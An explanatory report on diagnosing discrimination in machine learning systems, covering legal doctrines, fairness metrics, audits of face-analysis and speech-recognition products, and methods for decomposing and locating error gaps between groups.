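# Debugging Machine Learning Systems for Discrimination: What Documented Failures Show

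## Discrimination as a fault in a working system

A machine learning system is a computer program that derives its rules from examples. A developer gathers past cases, such as job applications and their outcomes, and runs a procedure that finds patterns linking the details of each case to its outcome. The resulting model scores each new case. Employers use such scores to sort applicants, welfare offices to choose whom to investigate, hospitals to allocate care, and police forces to identify faces. Some of these systems treat groups of people unequally. Most reported cases have been unintentional, according to the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan.

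In the abstract of a talk, *"Debugging" Discriminatory ML Systems*, the computer scientist Deborah Raji (2019) argues that a model does not work if it discriminates illegally against vulnerable and underrepresented groups. In Raji's view, the illegal behaviour negates the model's functionality just as much as overfitting does, a defect in which a model matches its training examples so closely that it fails on new ones. Raji uses the practice of software debugging to explain how to diagnose, report, address and prevent discriminatory models. The talk was for a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference. In the programme, the workshop's organisers called it a key challenge to correct systematic patterns of mistakes before anyone puts a model to use (ICLR, 2019).

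The claim covers only illegal discrimination, so the law sets the standard, and the same model could count as working in one country and broken in another. This narrow scope makes the claim hard to dismiss, because a hiring tool does not really serve its purpose if the company cannot lawfully use it.

### The debugging cycle

In ordinary software, a bug is a difference between what a program should do and what it does. To fix one, programmers state what the program should do, then reproduce the failure by finding conditions that trigger it reliably. They locate the cause and repair it. Then they rerun their tests, including those that passed before, because fixing one part of a program often breaks another.

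Each step is harder with a learning system. One rejected applicant proves little, so a tester usually has to reproduce the failure as a rate over many people. There is also rarely a faulty line of code to find. In *Conscientious Classification*, a guide for working data scientists, d'Alessandro, O'Neil and LaGatta (2019) point out that training the algorithm takes up a minority of a data scientist's time. Most of the time goes on somewhat subjective choices about what event to predict, where to sample data, how to clean it, and how to turn a score into a decision. Discrimination can enter at any of these stages.

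An employer that uses software to pick applicants for interview wants good workers, but its records have no direct measure of who is one. The developer therefore picks a recorded quantity for the model to predict, called the target variable, such as whether a past applicant got the job and stayed for two years. If one badly run department drove women out, the model will score women low because of that department's failings.

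The training data can be at fault even when the target variable is sound. A firm that has hired mostly from one group has more examples of that group, and Barocas and colleagues note that a model trained on them may make fewer errors on people from that group than on others.

Deleting race or sex from a model's inputs, the facts it receives about each person, often does not fix discrimination. The remaining inputs can include proxies, which are not protected traits themselves but carry information about one. For example, when Barocas and colleagues wrote, visiting the website Pinterest was slightly correlated with being female in the United States. That link alone is too weak to reveal anyone's sex, but a browsing history contains many such links, and together they can reveal it quite accurately. A model trained without the sex column can therefore end up making practically the same decisions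 as a model trained with it.

Training usually minimises total error, so errors on a small group count for little. Someone then sets a threshold, the score above which the system flags, matches or selects a person. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California used Amazon's face-matching product Rekognition, at its default setting, to compare members of the US Congress with a database of mugshots. It got 28 false matches, disproportionately of people of colour. Amazon replied that police should use a threshold of 95% or 99%, but it had promoted the service with thresholds of 80% or 85%, as *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) recounts.

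Finally, the fault can lie in how people use the system. Documents cited in the same paper show that Las Vegas police used "non-suitable" images in almost half of one year's face searches. Such images raise the chance of a false identification, however good the software is.

The location of the fault matters because a repair at a later stage may not fix it. Shifting the threshold in the employer's software would not help the women whose scores the target variable had already lowered. A test can miss the same fault, since equal error rates mean little if the tester measures errors against a bad target variable.

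### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Much of the answer to "what should the system do?" comes from discrimination law, which protects people on the basis of traits such as race, sex, age, religion and disability. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, as when a bank refuses a loan because the applicant is African American. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking rule disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. D'Alessandro and colleagues give the classic example of "redlining", the refusal of loans to people solely because of their postal code. European law makes roughly the same distinction, between direct and indirect discrimination.

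For disparate treatment the test follows from the definition: change the trait, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the decision changes. If *A* is the decision, *S* the protected trait and *X* everything else about the person, the quantity of interest is

E[*A* | *S* = 1, *X* = *x*] − E[*A* | *S* = 0, *X* = *x*],

the difference in expected outcome between two people who are alike in all but the trait. With human managers this is difficult to measure, because no two applicants are alike in everything the manager noticed. With software that takes a fixed set of inputs it is, in the word of d'Alessandro and colleagues, "trivial". The tester submits the same application twice with one field altered. This is a paired test, and it also works when the tester alters only a signal of the trait, such as a first name.

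Disparate impact takes longer to establish. In US employment law, the person suing must first show a sufficient difference between the groups' selection rates. The employer may answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The person suing can still win by identifying another practice that would serve the employer as well and discriminate less. A rule of thumb for the first step uses the selection ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. A ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. This threshold was only ever a guideline from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination. The EEOC voted to rescind it on 8 December 2026, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*, though liability for disparate impact remains.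 In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) criticize computer scientists for treating the 0.8 threshold as the whole of disparate impact and leaving out the argument about justification that follows.

The two doctrines can conflict when someone tries to fix a discriminatory system. The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, scrapped a promotion exam after Black firefighters passed it at a lower rate than white ones. White and Hispanic firefighters who would have qualified for promotion sued, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* the Supreme Court held that scrapping the results was disparate treatment. The legal scholar Pauline Kim, whom Barocas and colleagues cite, thinks the ruling was based on the harm to people who had spent time and money studying, and would not stop an employer from changing its practices in advance. If Kim is right, it is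 legally safer to fix a hiring model before its first use than after applicants have their results.

### The measures on one small table

Suppose the employer's software scores 200 applicants, half from group A and half from group B, and recommends everyone above the threshold. Suppose also, rather unrealistically, that the employer hires all 200 anyway and records after a year who did the job well.

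| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Above the threshold (recommended) | 60 | 40 |
| …of whom did the job well | 48 | 32 |
| Below the threshold (rejected) | 40 | 60 |
| …of whom did the job well | 12 | 18 |

The software recommends 60% of group A and 40% of group B. The selection ratio is 0.40 / 0.60, or about 0.67, which is below 0.8.

That might be because fewer people in group B were suited to the job, so the next step is to compare the software's mistakes. The false negative rate is the share of people with a condition whom the system misses, and here the condition is being a good worker. The software rejected 12 of the 60 good workers in group A (48 + 12), or 20%, and 18 of the 50 in group B, or 36%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom the system flags as having it. The software accepted 12 of the 40 unsuitable people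 in group A, or 30%, and 8 of the 50 in group B, or 16%. It rejected good workers from group B nearly twice as often as those from group A, and accepted unsuitable people from group A nearly twice as often as those from group B. In a fraud model, being flagged is the bad outcome, so the false positives are the people wronged.

A score is calibrated if people with the same score have the same actual outcome rate, whatever their group. If we treat the table as having two scores, high and low, then 48 of 60 high scorers in group A and 32 of 40 in group B did well, which is 80% in each group. Among low scorers, 30% did well in each group. The software is therefore perfectly calibrated, and its owner could truthfully say that a high score means the same thing for everybody, but its error rates are still unequal. Barocas and colleagues prove that when groups differ in how often the outcome occurs,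 an imperfect score generally cannot be calibrated and also have equal error rates. They add that ordinary training tends to produce calibration without any special effort, so calibration is weak evidence that a developer took care.

A disaggregated test reports errors separately for each group instead of as one average. Here the system made 150 right decisions out of 200, or 75%. Its accuracy was 76% for one group and 74% for the other, which looks nearly equal. The disparity appears only when the tester also separates the two kinds of error.

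Sample size matters too. If there were ten applicants per group and the system recommended six from A and four from B, the selection ratio would still be 0.67, but chance alone often produces a gap of two people. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, warns that single-number measures give such false alarms, especially when testers divide people by several traits at once, and recommends statistical tests that adapt to the size of the group. Below a certain size, the data cannot show whether the system discriminates.

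A gap between groups does not show what caused it. Men and women may be approved for loans at different rates overall, but at the same rate when the tester compares people with the same income and credit score. Such adjustments need care, because the factor held constant can itself be the means of discrimination. An employer might demand a degree that the job does not require, knowing that fewer people in one group have one. Comparing only graduates would then miss the discrimination.

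### What a tester can see

How much of the cycle a tester can complete depends on access. A tester with black-box access can submit inputs and see outputs, but cannot see the model, the code or the training data. That is enough for a paired test, and for a disaggregated test if the tester has examples with known answers, such as photographs of people whose identity is on record. Black-box testing can expose a bad default threshold, as the ACLU's test of Rekognition did, but it will not show why the errors happen. According to Ferrara, auditors of hiring and credit systems typically know the inputs, the protected traits and the resulting ranking, but not the scoring function. Ferrara's method for these auditors removes the part of the ranking that legitimate inputs account for, then checks whether the remainder depends on the protected trait.

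Outcome data are records of real decisions and what happened afterwards. A tester can use them to compute selection ratios, error rates and calibration for the system in use, and to see where staff overrode it, if someone recorded that. These records usually lack outcomes for the people the system rejected. In real life nobody would have hired the 100 rejected applicants in the table, so its last row would be blank and the tester could not compute the false negative rate. A tester can also miss a wrong target variable, because the recorded outcome is often the target variable itself. Finding that fault requires a second measure that is closer to what the system's users care about.

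Finding the causes of discrimination generally requires full access to the model and its training data. In 2011, the state of Idaho began building a formula to set Medicaid assistance limits for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. When people reported sudden, drastic cuts, the ACLU of Idaho asked how the state calculated the limits and learned that the method was a trade secret. A class action followed, and a court ordered disclosure, which showed that the state had discarded two-thirds of its historical records because of data entry errors and entries that made no sense, then fitted the formula to the rest. The cuts were visible from outside, but no number of test cases would have revealed the discarded records.

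Even a developer who has everything else needed to test a system for discrimination may lack data on a protected attribute such as race. A firm that never records race lowers its risk of disparate treatment but loses the means of detecting disparate impact. D'Alessandro and colleagues call this a paradox that firms, the law and society will have to negotiate.

### The case for calling it malfunction

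Raji and colleagues argue at greater length that critics of AI should first ask whether a system works. They think critics too often take the sellers' word that it does, and then debate whether it is ethical to use. For example, they say auditors of hiring tools check the 0.8 ratio but rarely ask whether the tool predicts anything about job performance. They reviewed a public repository of more than 800 incidents and controversies and selected 283 in which the reported harm came from a failure of the technology. They sorted the failures into impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment, and false or misleading claims about what a product can do.

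In one engineering failure, a testing company used voice recognition in 2015 to look for people who had sat English exams on behalf of international students in Britain. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as "invalid" and another 39% as "questionable", and the Home Office started cancelling visas without having the expertise to check the results. Experts later estimated the error rate at anywhere from 1% to 30%. Whether or not voice recognition has a place in immigration control, nobody had first established that the system could tell a cheat from an honest student.

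Complaints that a product does not work have practical advantages. Such a product has no benefits to weigh against its harms, and errors are easier to measure than injustice. More laws also apply, since consumer protection agencies can act on deceptive claims and the buyer may have a warranty claim. Discrimination cases get easier too, because a tool that fails to predict job performance cannot pass the business necessity step. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues that under civil rights law, the one question about any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires.

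This supports Raji's 2019 claim less directly than one might expect. In the talk, Raji treats discrimination as itself the malfunction, but in the later paper Raji and colleagues keep the two apart. They find functionality hard to define. Fitness for intended use fails as a definition because some intended uses are impossible, and living up to the vendor's claims fails because the vendor may have promised too little. They reject "meeting stakeholder expectations" as too broad because it would bring in the wider ethics of AI. Their cases show that many harmful systems were also bad at their stated task.

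Discrimination is harder to describe as a fault when the model is good at its task. When groups differ in how often the outcome occurs, even the best possible predictor will generally have unequal error rates. Some legal scholars also think an employer can easily show business necessity once a model predicts something job-related, though Kim reads the statute as more demanding. Accuracy figures don't help a critic of such a model, who has to show that lawful and equal treatment was part of the model's task from the start.

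### Faults in the purpose or the institution

Selbst and colleagues doubt that the search for discrimination should take place inside the model at all. Computer scientists work by abstraction, describing a component by its inputs and outputs and ignoring the rest. Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness is a property of whole social and legal systems, such as employment or criminal justice, and that calling a model fair apart from its setting is a category error.

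Their main example is a score that estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date. The defendant is affected by the judge's decision to order release, bail or detention, and judges do not follow the scores consistently. A developer may guarantee that certain thresholds keep racial disparity under some percentage, but the guarantee no longer holds once judges depart from the scores, and it may be useless if they depart more readily for some defendants than for others. At the invented employer, suppose a manager interviews all 60 recommended applicants from group A but only 30 of the 40 from group B. The selection ratio drops from 0.67 to 0.5 with no change to the software.

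Selbst and colleagues call this the framing trap, and they describe four more. A tool that suited one court may mislead in another. A formula may be used in place of a concept of fairness that is partly about procedure and always open to dispute. A new tool may also change how people make decisions. Judges who see a score for dangerousness at sentencing may come to favour locking people up over the other purposes of punishment, which have no score. A team that starts with the technology never asks whether anyone should build it. Barocas and colleagues suggest providing transport and child care so that defendants can attend court, rather than predicting who will miss a court date and punishing them for it. Some tasks cannot be fixed at all. In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced software to infer criminality from a person's face "with no racial bias". Equal error rates would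 not have fixed it, because a face holds no evidence of crime.

The objection is right about how people usually do this work, but it is weaker against the debugging cycle itself, because "what the system should do" need not describe the model alone. A court can require that defendants appear for their hearings and that it does not detain one group more than another at the same risk. The fault may then lie in the judge's habits or the bail rules, as well as in the threshold or the training data, and removing the model is one possible repair. (At the same ICLR workshop where Raji spoke, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin presented an opinion piece titled "Don't debug your black box, replace it".) Selbst and colleagues similarly recommend defining the system to include at least one technical and one social element, though they concede that a definition that included everything would be useless.

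The comparison with software is weaker when it comes to who sets the requirement. A programmer normally gets it from a client, but for a court or an employer it is a political matter that changes with legislation, lawsuits and public argument. Selbst and colleagues suggest that when software screens résumés, wrongly rejecting an applicant may matter more than wasting an interview, while in criminal justice the worst error may be a false positive that keeps someone in jail. Reasonable people could dispute either judgment. Testing can show that a system misses a stated requirement, but someone has to choose the requirement first, and the people these systems score usually have little say in that choice.

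## Measuring errors group by group in face analysis and speech recognition

The simplest requirement to test is that a product makes mistakes about equally often for every group. Face analysis and speech recognition suit this test because a person can look at a photograph or listen to a recording and write down the correct answer. The tester only needs to be able to run the product and see its output. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known example, tested three commercial products that label a face as male or female. The highest error rate among the three was 34.7% for darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

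### The disaggregated test, step by step

The tester first chooses the groups, including intersections such as darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru grouped faces by skin type rather than race, because skin colour varies widely within a racial category and the categories themselves differ between countries. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Three of its six types can apply to people seen as white, so it is coarse for everyone else. Three people labelled the photographs, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. To reduce the effect of labels that were off by one type, they merged Types I–III into "lighter" and Types IV–VI into "darker".

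The next step is to get a test set with enough people in every group. The existing sets were too unbalanced. IJB-A, a US government set of 500 public figures, was 79.6% lighter-skinned, and only 4.4% of it, about 22 people, were darker-skinned women. Adience, a common test set for gender classification, was 86.2% lighter-skinned. The makers of many older collections also gathered faces with face detection software, so anyone the software tended to miss was also missing from the test.

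Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. All six countries have many women in parliament, and the African and Nordic populations are near opposite ends of the skin colour range. The set was 44.6% female and 46.4% darker-skinned.

The third step is to submit every case to the product as customers would use it. In April and May 2017 the researchers ran the portraits through the gender classifiers of Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. They labeled each person's gender based on names, titles and appearance, and used only two categories because the products did.

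Finally, the tester computes an error rate for each group, with a confidence interval, which is the range of true rates that the data reasonably support. For an error rate *p* measured on *n* people, the usual 95% interval is roughly *p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). IBM's 34.7% error rate on 271 darker-skinned women has an interval of about 29% to 40%, far above the rate for any other group. Detecting smaller gaps requires larger samples. With 100 people per group and error rates of 10% and 15%, the gap is 5 points, give or take 9, so it could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 people per group, the gap is 5 points, give or take 3.

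| Share misclassified | Microsoft | IBM | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,270 faces | 6.3% | 12.1% | 10.0% |
| Darker-skinned women (271) | 20.8% | 34.7% | 34.5% |
| Darker-skinned men (318) | 6.0% | 12.0% | 0.7% |
| Lighter-skinned women (296) | 1.7% | 7.1% | 6.0% |
| Lighter-skinned men (385) | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

(The paper defines these figures as one minus the positive predictive value, but they behave like ordinary misclassification rates: weighted by group size, they add up to the overall rate.)

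The Face++ column is the best argument for testing combinations of skin type and gender. A test by skin type alone would have given an error rate of 16.5% for darker-skinned people, which is far from the actual rate for either the men or the women.

An overall error rate depends on who is in the test set. If IBM's product had made errors at these same rates on a set with the make-up of IJB-A, its overall error rate would have been

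0.044 × 34.7% + 0.160 × 12.0% + 0.202 × 7.1% + 0.594 × 0.3% ≈ 5.1%,

less than half of the 12.1% it scored on the parliamentarians. The software would be no better, but darker-skinned women would hardly count. A company that tested only on such a set could honestly advertise 95% accuracy.

### What the face test could not settle

The portraits from Europe were generally sharper than those from Africa and varied less in pose, so poor photographs might have caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this using only the South African portraits, which were consistent in quality and included both lighter and darker faces. The pattern held, with Microsoft's product misclassifying 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. This is good evidence about darker-skinned women, of whom there were about 154, but weaker evidence about lighter-skinned women. There were only about 27 of them,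 and zero errors in 27 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 10%.

The test did not reveal the cause either. None of the companies disclosed its training data, so Buolamwini and Gebru could not check their suspicion that darker skin might be correlated with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in that data. They also could not adjust the thresholds, which the companies had fixed. The figures describe products from 2017, which the companies later changed and researchers re-audited.

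### Matching recordings in speech recognition

Speech adds a difficulty because people say different things. If one group talks about harder subjects, a recogniser will make more mistakes on that group's speech for reasons unrelated to voice or dialect. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues dealt with this in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020) partly by matching recordings and partly by checking the words spoken.

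Researchers tested speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. The Black speakers lived in Washington, DC, in Rochester, New York, and in Princeville, a small community in North Carolina. The white speakers lived in Sacramento and in rural Humboldt County, California. The researchers selected 2,141 snippets from each group's interviews, averaging 17 seconds, and matched the two sets by the speakers' age and gender and by snippet length. They measured errors against human transcripts.

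The standard measure is the word error rate,

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*,

where *S* is the number of words the machine replaced with others, *D* the number it left out, *I* the number it inserted, and *N* the number of words in the human transcript. If someone says "and my mother was a teacher" and the machine writes "in my mother was teacher", there is one substitution and one deletion in six words, for a rate of 0.33.

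Averaged over the five products, the error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Microsoft's recogniser did best overall, at 0.27 and 0.15, and Apple's did worst, at 0.45 and 0.23. The racial gap was larger among men (0.41 for Black men and 0.21 for white men) than among women (0.30 and 0.17).

These averages understate the problem for someone who needs a usable transcript. If a transcript is useless when at least half its words are wrong, then 23% of the Black speakers' snippets produced useless transcripts, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers' snippets.

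The published standard errors of these averages are at most 0.006, but they probably overstate the result's precision, because the snippets came from only 115 people and snippets from the same person are not independent evidence. Confidence intervals that accounted for this would be wider, but they seem unlikely to be wide enough to cast doubt on a gap of 16 points.

### Sound or language

A speech recogniser of that period had two main parts. An acoustic model linked sounds to possible words, and a language model estimated which words were likely to follow one another. Koenecke and colleagues could not inspect the inner workings of the products, but they found three ways to test which part was at fault.

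They first checked vocabulary, pooling all the words each product ever produced to reconstruct a minimum vocabulary for it. Google's contained 98.7% of the words Black speakers used and 98.6% of those white speakers used, so missing words could not explain the gap.

They then measured how predictable the sentences were, using three public language models as stand-ins for the hidden commercial ones. Their measure was perplexity, which is roughly the number of plausible next words at each point, so lower is easier. With GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, perplexity was 45 for the Black speakers' snippets and 55 for the white speakers'. The Black speakers' sentences should, if anything, have been easier to transcribe. Some constructions were harder to predict, however. "He a pastor", which omits the verb as African American English allows, had a perplexity of 305, compared with 67 for "he's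 a pastor".

For the last and most direct check, the researchers found 206 pairs of short phrases in which a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and about the same age said exactly the same words. Error rates were still about twice as high for the Black speakers in most of the products, for example 0.13 against 0.07 with Microsoft's. Because the words were identical, the gap had to come mostly from how the acoustic models handled differences in pronunciation, rhythm and pitch. The researchers thought the likely cause was too little training audio from Black speakers. This inference is reasonable, but nobody outside the companies could confirm it.

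All the white speakers lived in California and all the Black speakers in the East, so region might explain the difference in error rates between them. Koenecke and colleagues addressed this with a linguist's count of African American English features in 150 snippets. Error rates were higher in the places where people used more of these features. In Rochester, where people used few, the median error rate was 0.20, close to Sacramento's 0.18.

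Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, later compared speakers within a single region, the Pacific Northwest. Four commercial products, tested in 2022, had average error rates of 15% for white speakers, 20% for Black speakers, 21% for members of the Yakama Nation and 23% for Mexican American speakers. But each group had only four speakers, and IBM's product had the same error rate for Black and white speakers, so the result supports Koenecke and colleagues' findings only weakly.

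Newer work complicates the acoustic explanation. In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) ran 10,036 utterances by 223 Black speakers through five models. They compared a pronunciation feature, the shortening of final consonants ("tes'" for "test"), with a grammatical one, the missing "is" or "are". The missing verb raised the error rate of the whole utterance more than the shortened consonant, which mostly caused errors in the word it was in. When both occurred, their effects added up, though the researchers could not rule out a moderate interaction.

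The two findings are compatible. In the snippets that Koenecke's linguist coded, pronunciation features were seven times as common as grammatical ones, so pronunciation causes more errors in total, even though a missing verb may cause more each time it occurs.

### Speech systems in 2025 and 2026

Speech recognisers have improved a great deal since 2020, and many now use a large language model to turn the processed audio into text. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine freely available models on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading the same prompts, so differences in vocabulary could not explain gaps in error rates between groups. Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group in all nine models. In eight, the 95% intervals for Black and white speakers did not overlap.

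| Model | Black speakers | White speakers | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large | 41.6% | 26.3% | 15.3 | 1.6 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 12.1% | 7.6% | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 10.2% | 9.4% | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% | 5.7 | 3.0 |

OpenAI's Whisper is the fairest of these models by either measure, and the only one whose intervals overlapped. But Qwen, which has the largest ratio, transcribes Black speakers most accurately. The ratio can grow even when errors fall for every group, because it rises as the better-served group's error rate approaches zero. It also depends on which groups are compared. Ginjala and colleagues divide the highest group error rate by the lowest, which gives Whisper a poor score of 3.1 because its error rate for Asian speakers was only 3.3%. They recommend reporting each group's error rate as well as a ratio, which seems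 the minimum.

They also expected that language models trained on standard written English might widen the racial gap, but found no such effect. Among the accurate models, Granite, which contains a large language model, had the lowest worst-to-best ratio. For accents, the ratio tended to be higher in models that compress the audio heavily before passing it on. This again suggests a fault in how the models process audio, but the evidence comes from a handful of models with different training data, and the pattern was reversed for ethnicity.

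Making a model larger does not always close such gaps. Whisper's error rate on Indian-accented English fell from 17.6% in the small version to 13.2% in the medium one, then rose to 19.0% in the largest. About half of the largest model's errors were words that nobody had said, including loops such as "the 1st day of the 1st day of". The same model inserted few words for American accents. Mojarad and Tang found that larger or better-trained versions made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the effect of either dialect feature.

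In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings with varied accents. In each set, they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the most errors. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 points. It narrowed significantly over time in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those it widened again with the latest releases. Accuracy for minority accents also varied more from one system to the next. On one set of sentences, the error rate for speakers with a Nkore accent, from Uganda, rose by 65 points between a version of Whisper and the next system, made by Meta.

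That comparison is a little unfair, since a different company built the second system for a different purpose, to cover more than a thousand languages. The gap is also larger than a typical one because it uses the worst of up to 22 accents. But Metzger and colleagues have a convincing explanation for the jumps. Developers use standard test sets much as programmers rerun old tests after a change, but only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the systems' technical reports took accents into account at all. So a developer may never learn that a change broke recognition of Nkore-accented English, though they would notice the same problem with American English at once.

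Closed voice assistants are harder to test because they reply in speech instead of supplying a transcript. In *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) had 24 synthetic voices of different genders, ages and accents read the same 120 texts, and scored the assistants' answers to questions about each text. To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, they repeatedly reassigned whole voices to groups at random, which avoids counting many recordings of one voice as independent evidence. They report that two closed models answered differently depending on the voice. Synthetic voices keep the comparison tightly controlled, but all 24 came from one speech generator, and a real Indian or Mexican speaker may sound quite different from its imitation.

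### Splitting an error gap into bias, variance and noise

When a disaggregated test finds a gap in error rates between groups, the developer has to decide whether to gather more data, change the model or collect different information about people. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, offer a way to decide by dividing each group's error into three parts. The method requires retraining the model, so an outside auditor usually cannot use it.

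If we train the same kind of model many times, each time on a new random sample of people, the models will mostly agree on a prediction for any given person. This is called the main prediction. The optimal prediction is the best anyone could make from the available inputs. The three parts are as follows.

- Noise is the error of the optimal prediction. It remains because the inputs do not contain everything that affects the outcome.
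- Bias is the loss from the main prediction differing from the optimal one. It arises when the model is too simple or otherwise of the wrong kind. (This is the statistical meaning of the word and has nothing to do with prejudice.)
- Variance is the loss from individual models differing from the main prediction. It is high when there are too few training examples for the model's complexity.

If *N*, *B* and *V* stand for a group's average noise, bias and variance, the gap between groups 0 and 1 is

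Γ = |(*N*₀ − *N*₁) + (*B*₀ − *B*₁) + (*V*₀ − *V*₁)|.

For yes-or-no predictions the terms carry weights, because random variation sometimes corrects a model that is usually wrong.

Suppose the error is 10% for one group (6 points from noise, 2 from bias and 2 from variance) and 20% for another (7 from noise, 3 from bias and 10 from variance). Variance accounts for 8 of the 10 points of difference, so the developer should gather more examples, especially from the second group. A difference in bias would call for a more flexible model, and a difference in noise would call for new input variables.

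If the noise differs between groups, even the optimal model has an error gap, since it has no bias or variance to offset the difference. The only ways to remove the gap are to measure something new or to add bias or variance, which usually means making predictions worse for the better-served group. Chen and colleagues object that many standard fairness methods add bias or variance before anyone has checked whether better data would help. They argue that in medicine it would be wrong to make some patients' predictions worse on purpose.

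### Learning curves

Nobody can observe the three parts directly, but a developer can estimate them by training on samples of increasing size and plotting each group's error. Such learning curves usually follow the form

error = α*n*^(−β) + δ,

where *n* is the number of training examples. The first term shrinks as data accumulate. The floor, δ, is what would remain with unlimited data, so it contains the noise and any bias. The invented figures below show why one measurement is not enough.

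| Training examples | Group A | Group B, if it lacks data | Group B, if inputs are poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.3% | 17.6% | 18.3% |
| 10,000 | 7.0% | 9.0% | 14.0% |
| 100,000 | 5.6% | 6.3% | 12.6% |

At 1,000 examples, the two versions of group B look almost the same. In the first, the curves approach the same floor, so more data nearly closes the gap. In the second, the floors are 7 points apart, and more data of the same kind will not close that gap. The developer should then try other kinds of model. Noise does not depend on the model, so if a more flexible model narrows the gap at the floor, bias was part of the cause. If no model narrows it, the problem is more likely in the inputs.

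Chen and colleagues tried this on three tasks. The first was to predict from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. The model wrongly put 45% of high-earning women and 39% of high-earning men in the low-income group. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 training examples cut the gap in false negative rates by 40%. Extrapolating to unlimited data, the researchers estimated that a gap of 4 percentage points would remain. A shortage of data therefore explained only part of the problem.

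In the second task, a model used clinical notes to predict which intensive care patients at a Boston hospital would die there. White patients made up 71% of the data but did not have the lowest error rate, so group size alone could not explain the differences in error between groups. Among patients whose notes concerned cancer, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, and the learning curves gave little reason to expect that more notes would help. The researchers recommended adding laboratory results and fuller patient histories.

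The third task was to predict a book's rating from the text of its review. The model did worse on books by women, who wrote only 18% of the reviewed books. The estimated minimum errors for the two groups were almost equal, and when the researchers added only reviews of women's books to the training data, the error for women fell below the error for men.

The extrapolations deserve some caution. In the book example, the measured squared errors were 0.22 for men and 0.36 for women, while the fitted floors were about 0.001, which meant extending the curve far beyond the measurements. Chen and colleagues warn that floors are hard to estimate. They also assume that the recorded outcome is the right thing to predict, so their method cannot detect a bad target variable.

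Even so, the method helps to explain the speech results. Adding data reduces a group's variance mainly when the data resembles that group, so hundreds of thousands of additional hours of mostly standard English may do little for a rare accent. Balancing the data is not always enough either. Mojarad and Tang cite research on Irish in which a recogniser trained on equal amounts of each dialect still performed unequally. Some of that gap must have had a cause other than the amount of data, such as a model that suited one dialect better.

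### Searching for groups nobody listed

So far the tester has chosen the groups in advance and can easily overlook one, but Chen and colleagues also searched the data for groups. In the income task, they split people by each input in turn and found that the gap in error rates between women and men was mainly in executive and managerial jobs, where the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. In other occupations the figures were much closer, at 54% and 46%. For the hospital patients, they used software to sort the notes into 50 topics and compared error rates within each, which is how they found the cancer patients.

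Other tools automate more of the search. SliceFinder and SliceLine, two of the tools listed in *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), look for combinations of recorded attributes with high error rates, such as women over 60 in a certain region. Domino and Spotlight work on images and other data without such attributes. They group cases that the model represents similarly and look for clusters with many errors. A person then has to work out what the cases in a cluster have in common.

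When a tester checks many groups, some can look badly served by chance. Twenty yes-or-no attributes define 800 groups if one or two attributes are used at a time, and about 3.5 billion if any number may be combined. If a model treated everyone alike and the tester checked the 800 groups at the usual 5% significance level, about 40 would falsely appear badly served. Even with only 26 separate groups and no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm is 74%.

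The cancer finding is open to this doubt because the data included 832 Hispanic patients, fewer than 17 per topic on average, and the researchers singled out the topics with the largest differences after looking at all 50. They averaged over 50 random splits of the data, which reduces the effect of chance in how the data was split, but every split used the same patients.

The main safeguard is to search for groups in one part of the data and test them in another, so that the same errors aren't used both to find a group and to confirm the finding. *SubROC* (2025) does this for models that make yes-or-no predictions. For each group it finds, it draws 1,000 random sets of people from the second part of the data, each with the same size and mix of outcomes as the group, and checks how often their scores are as unusual as the group's.

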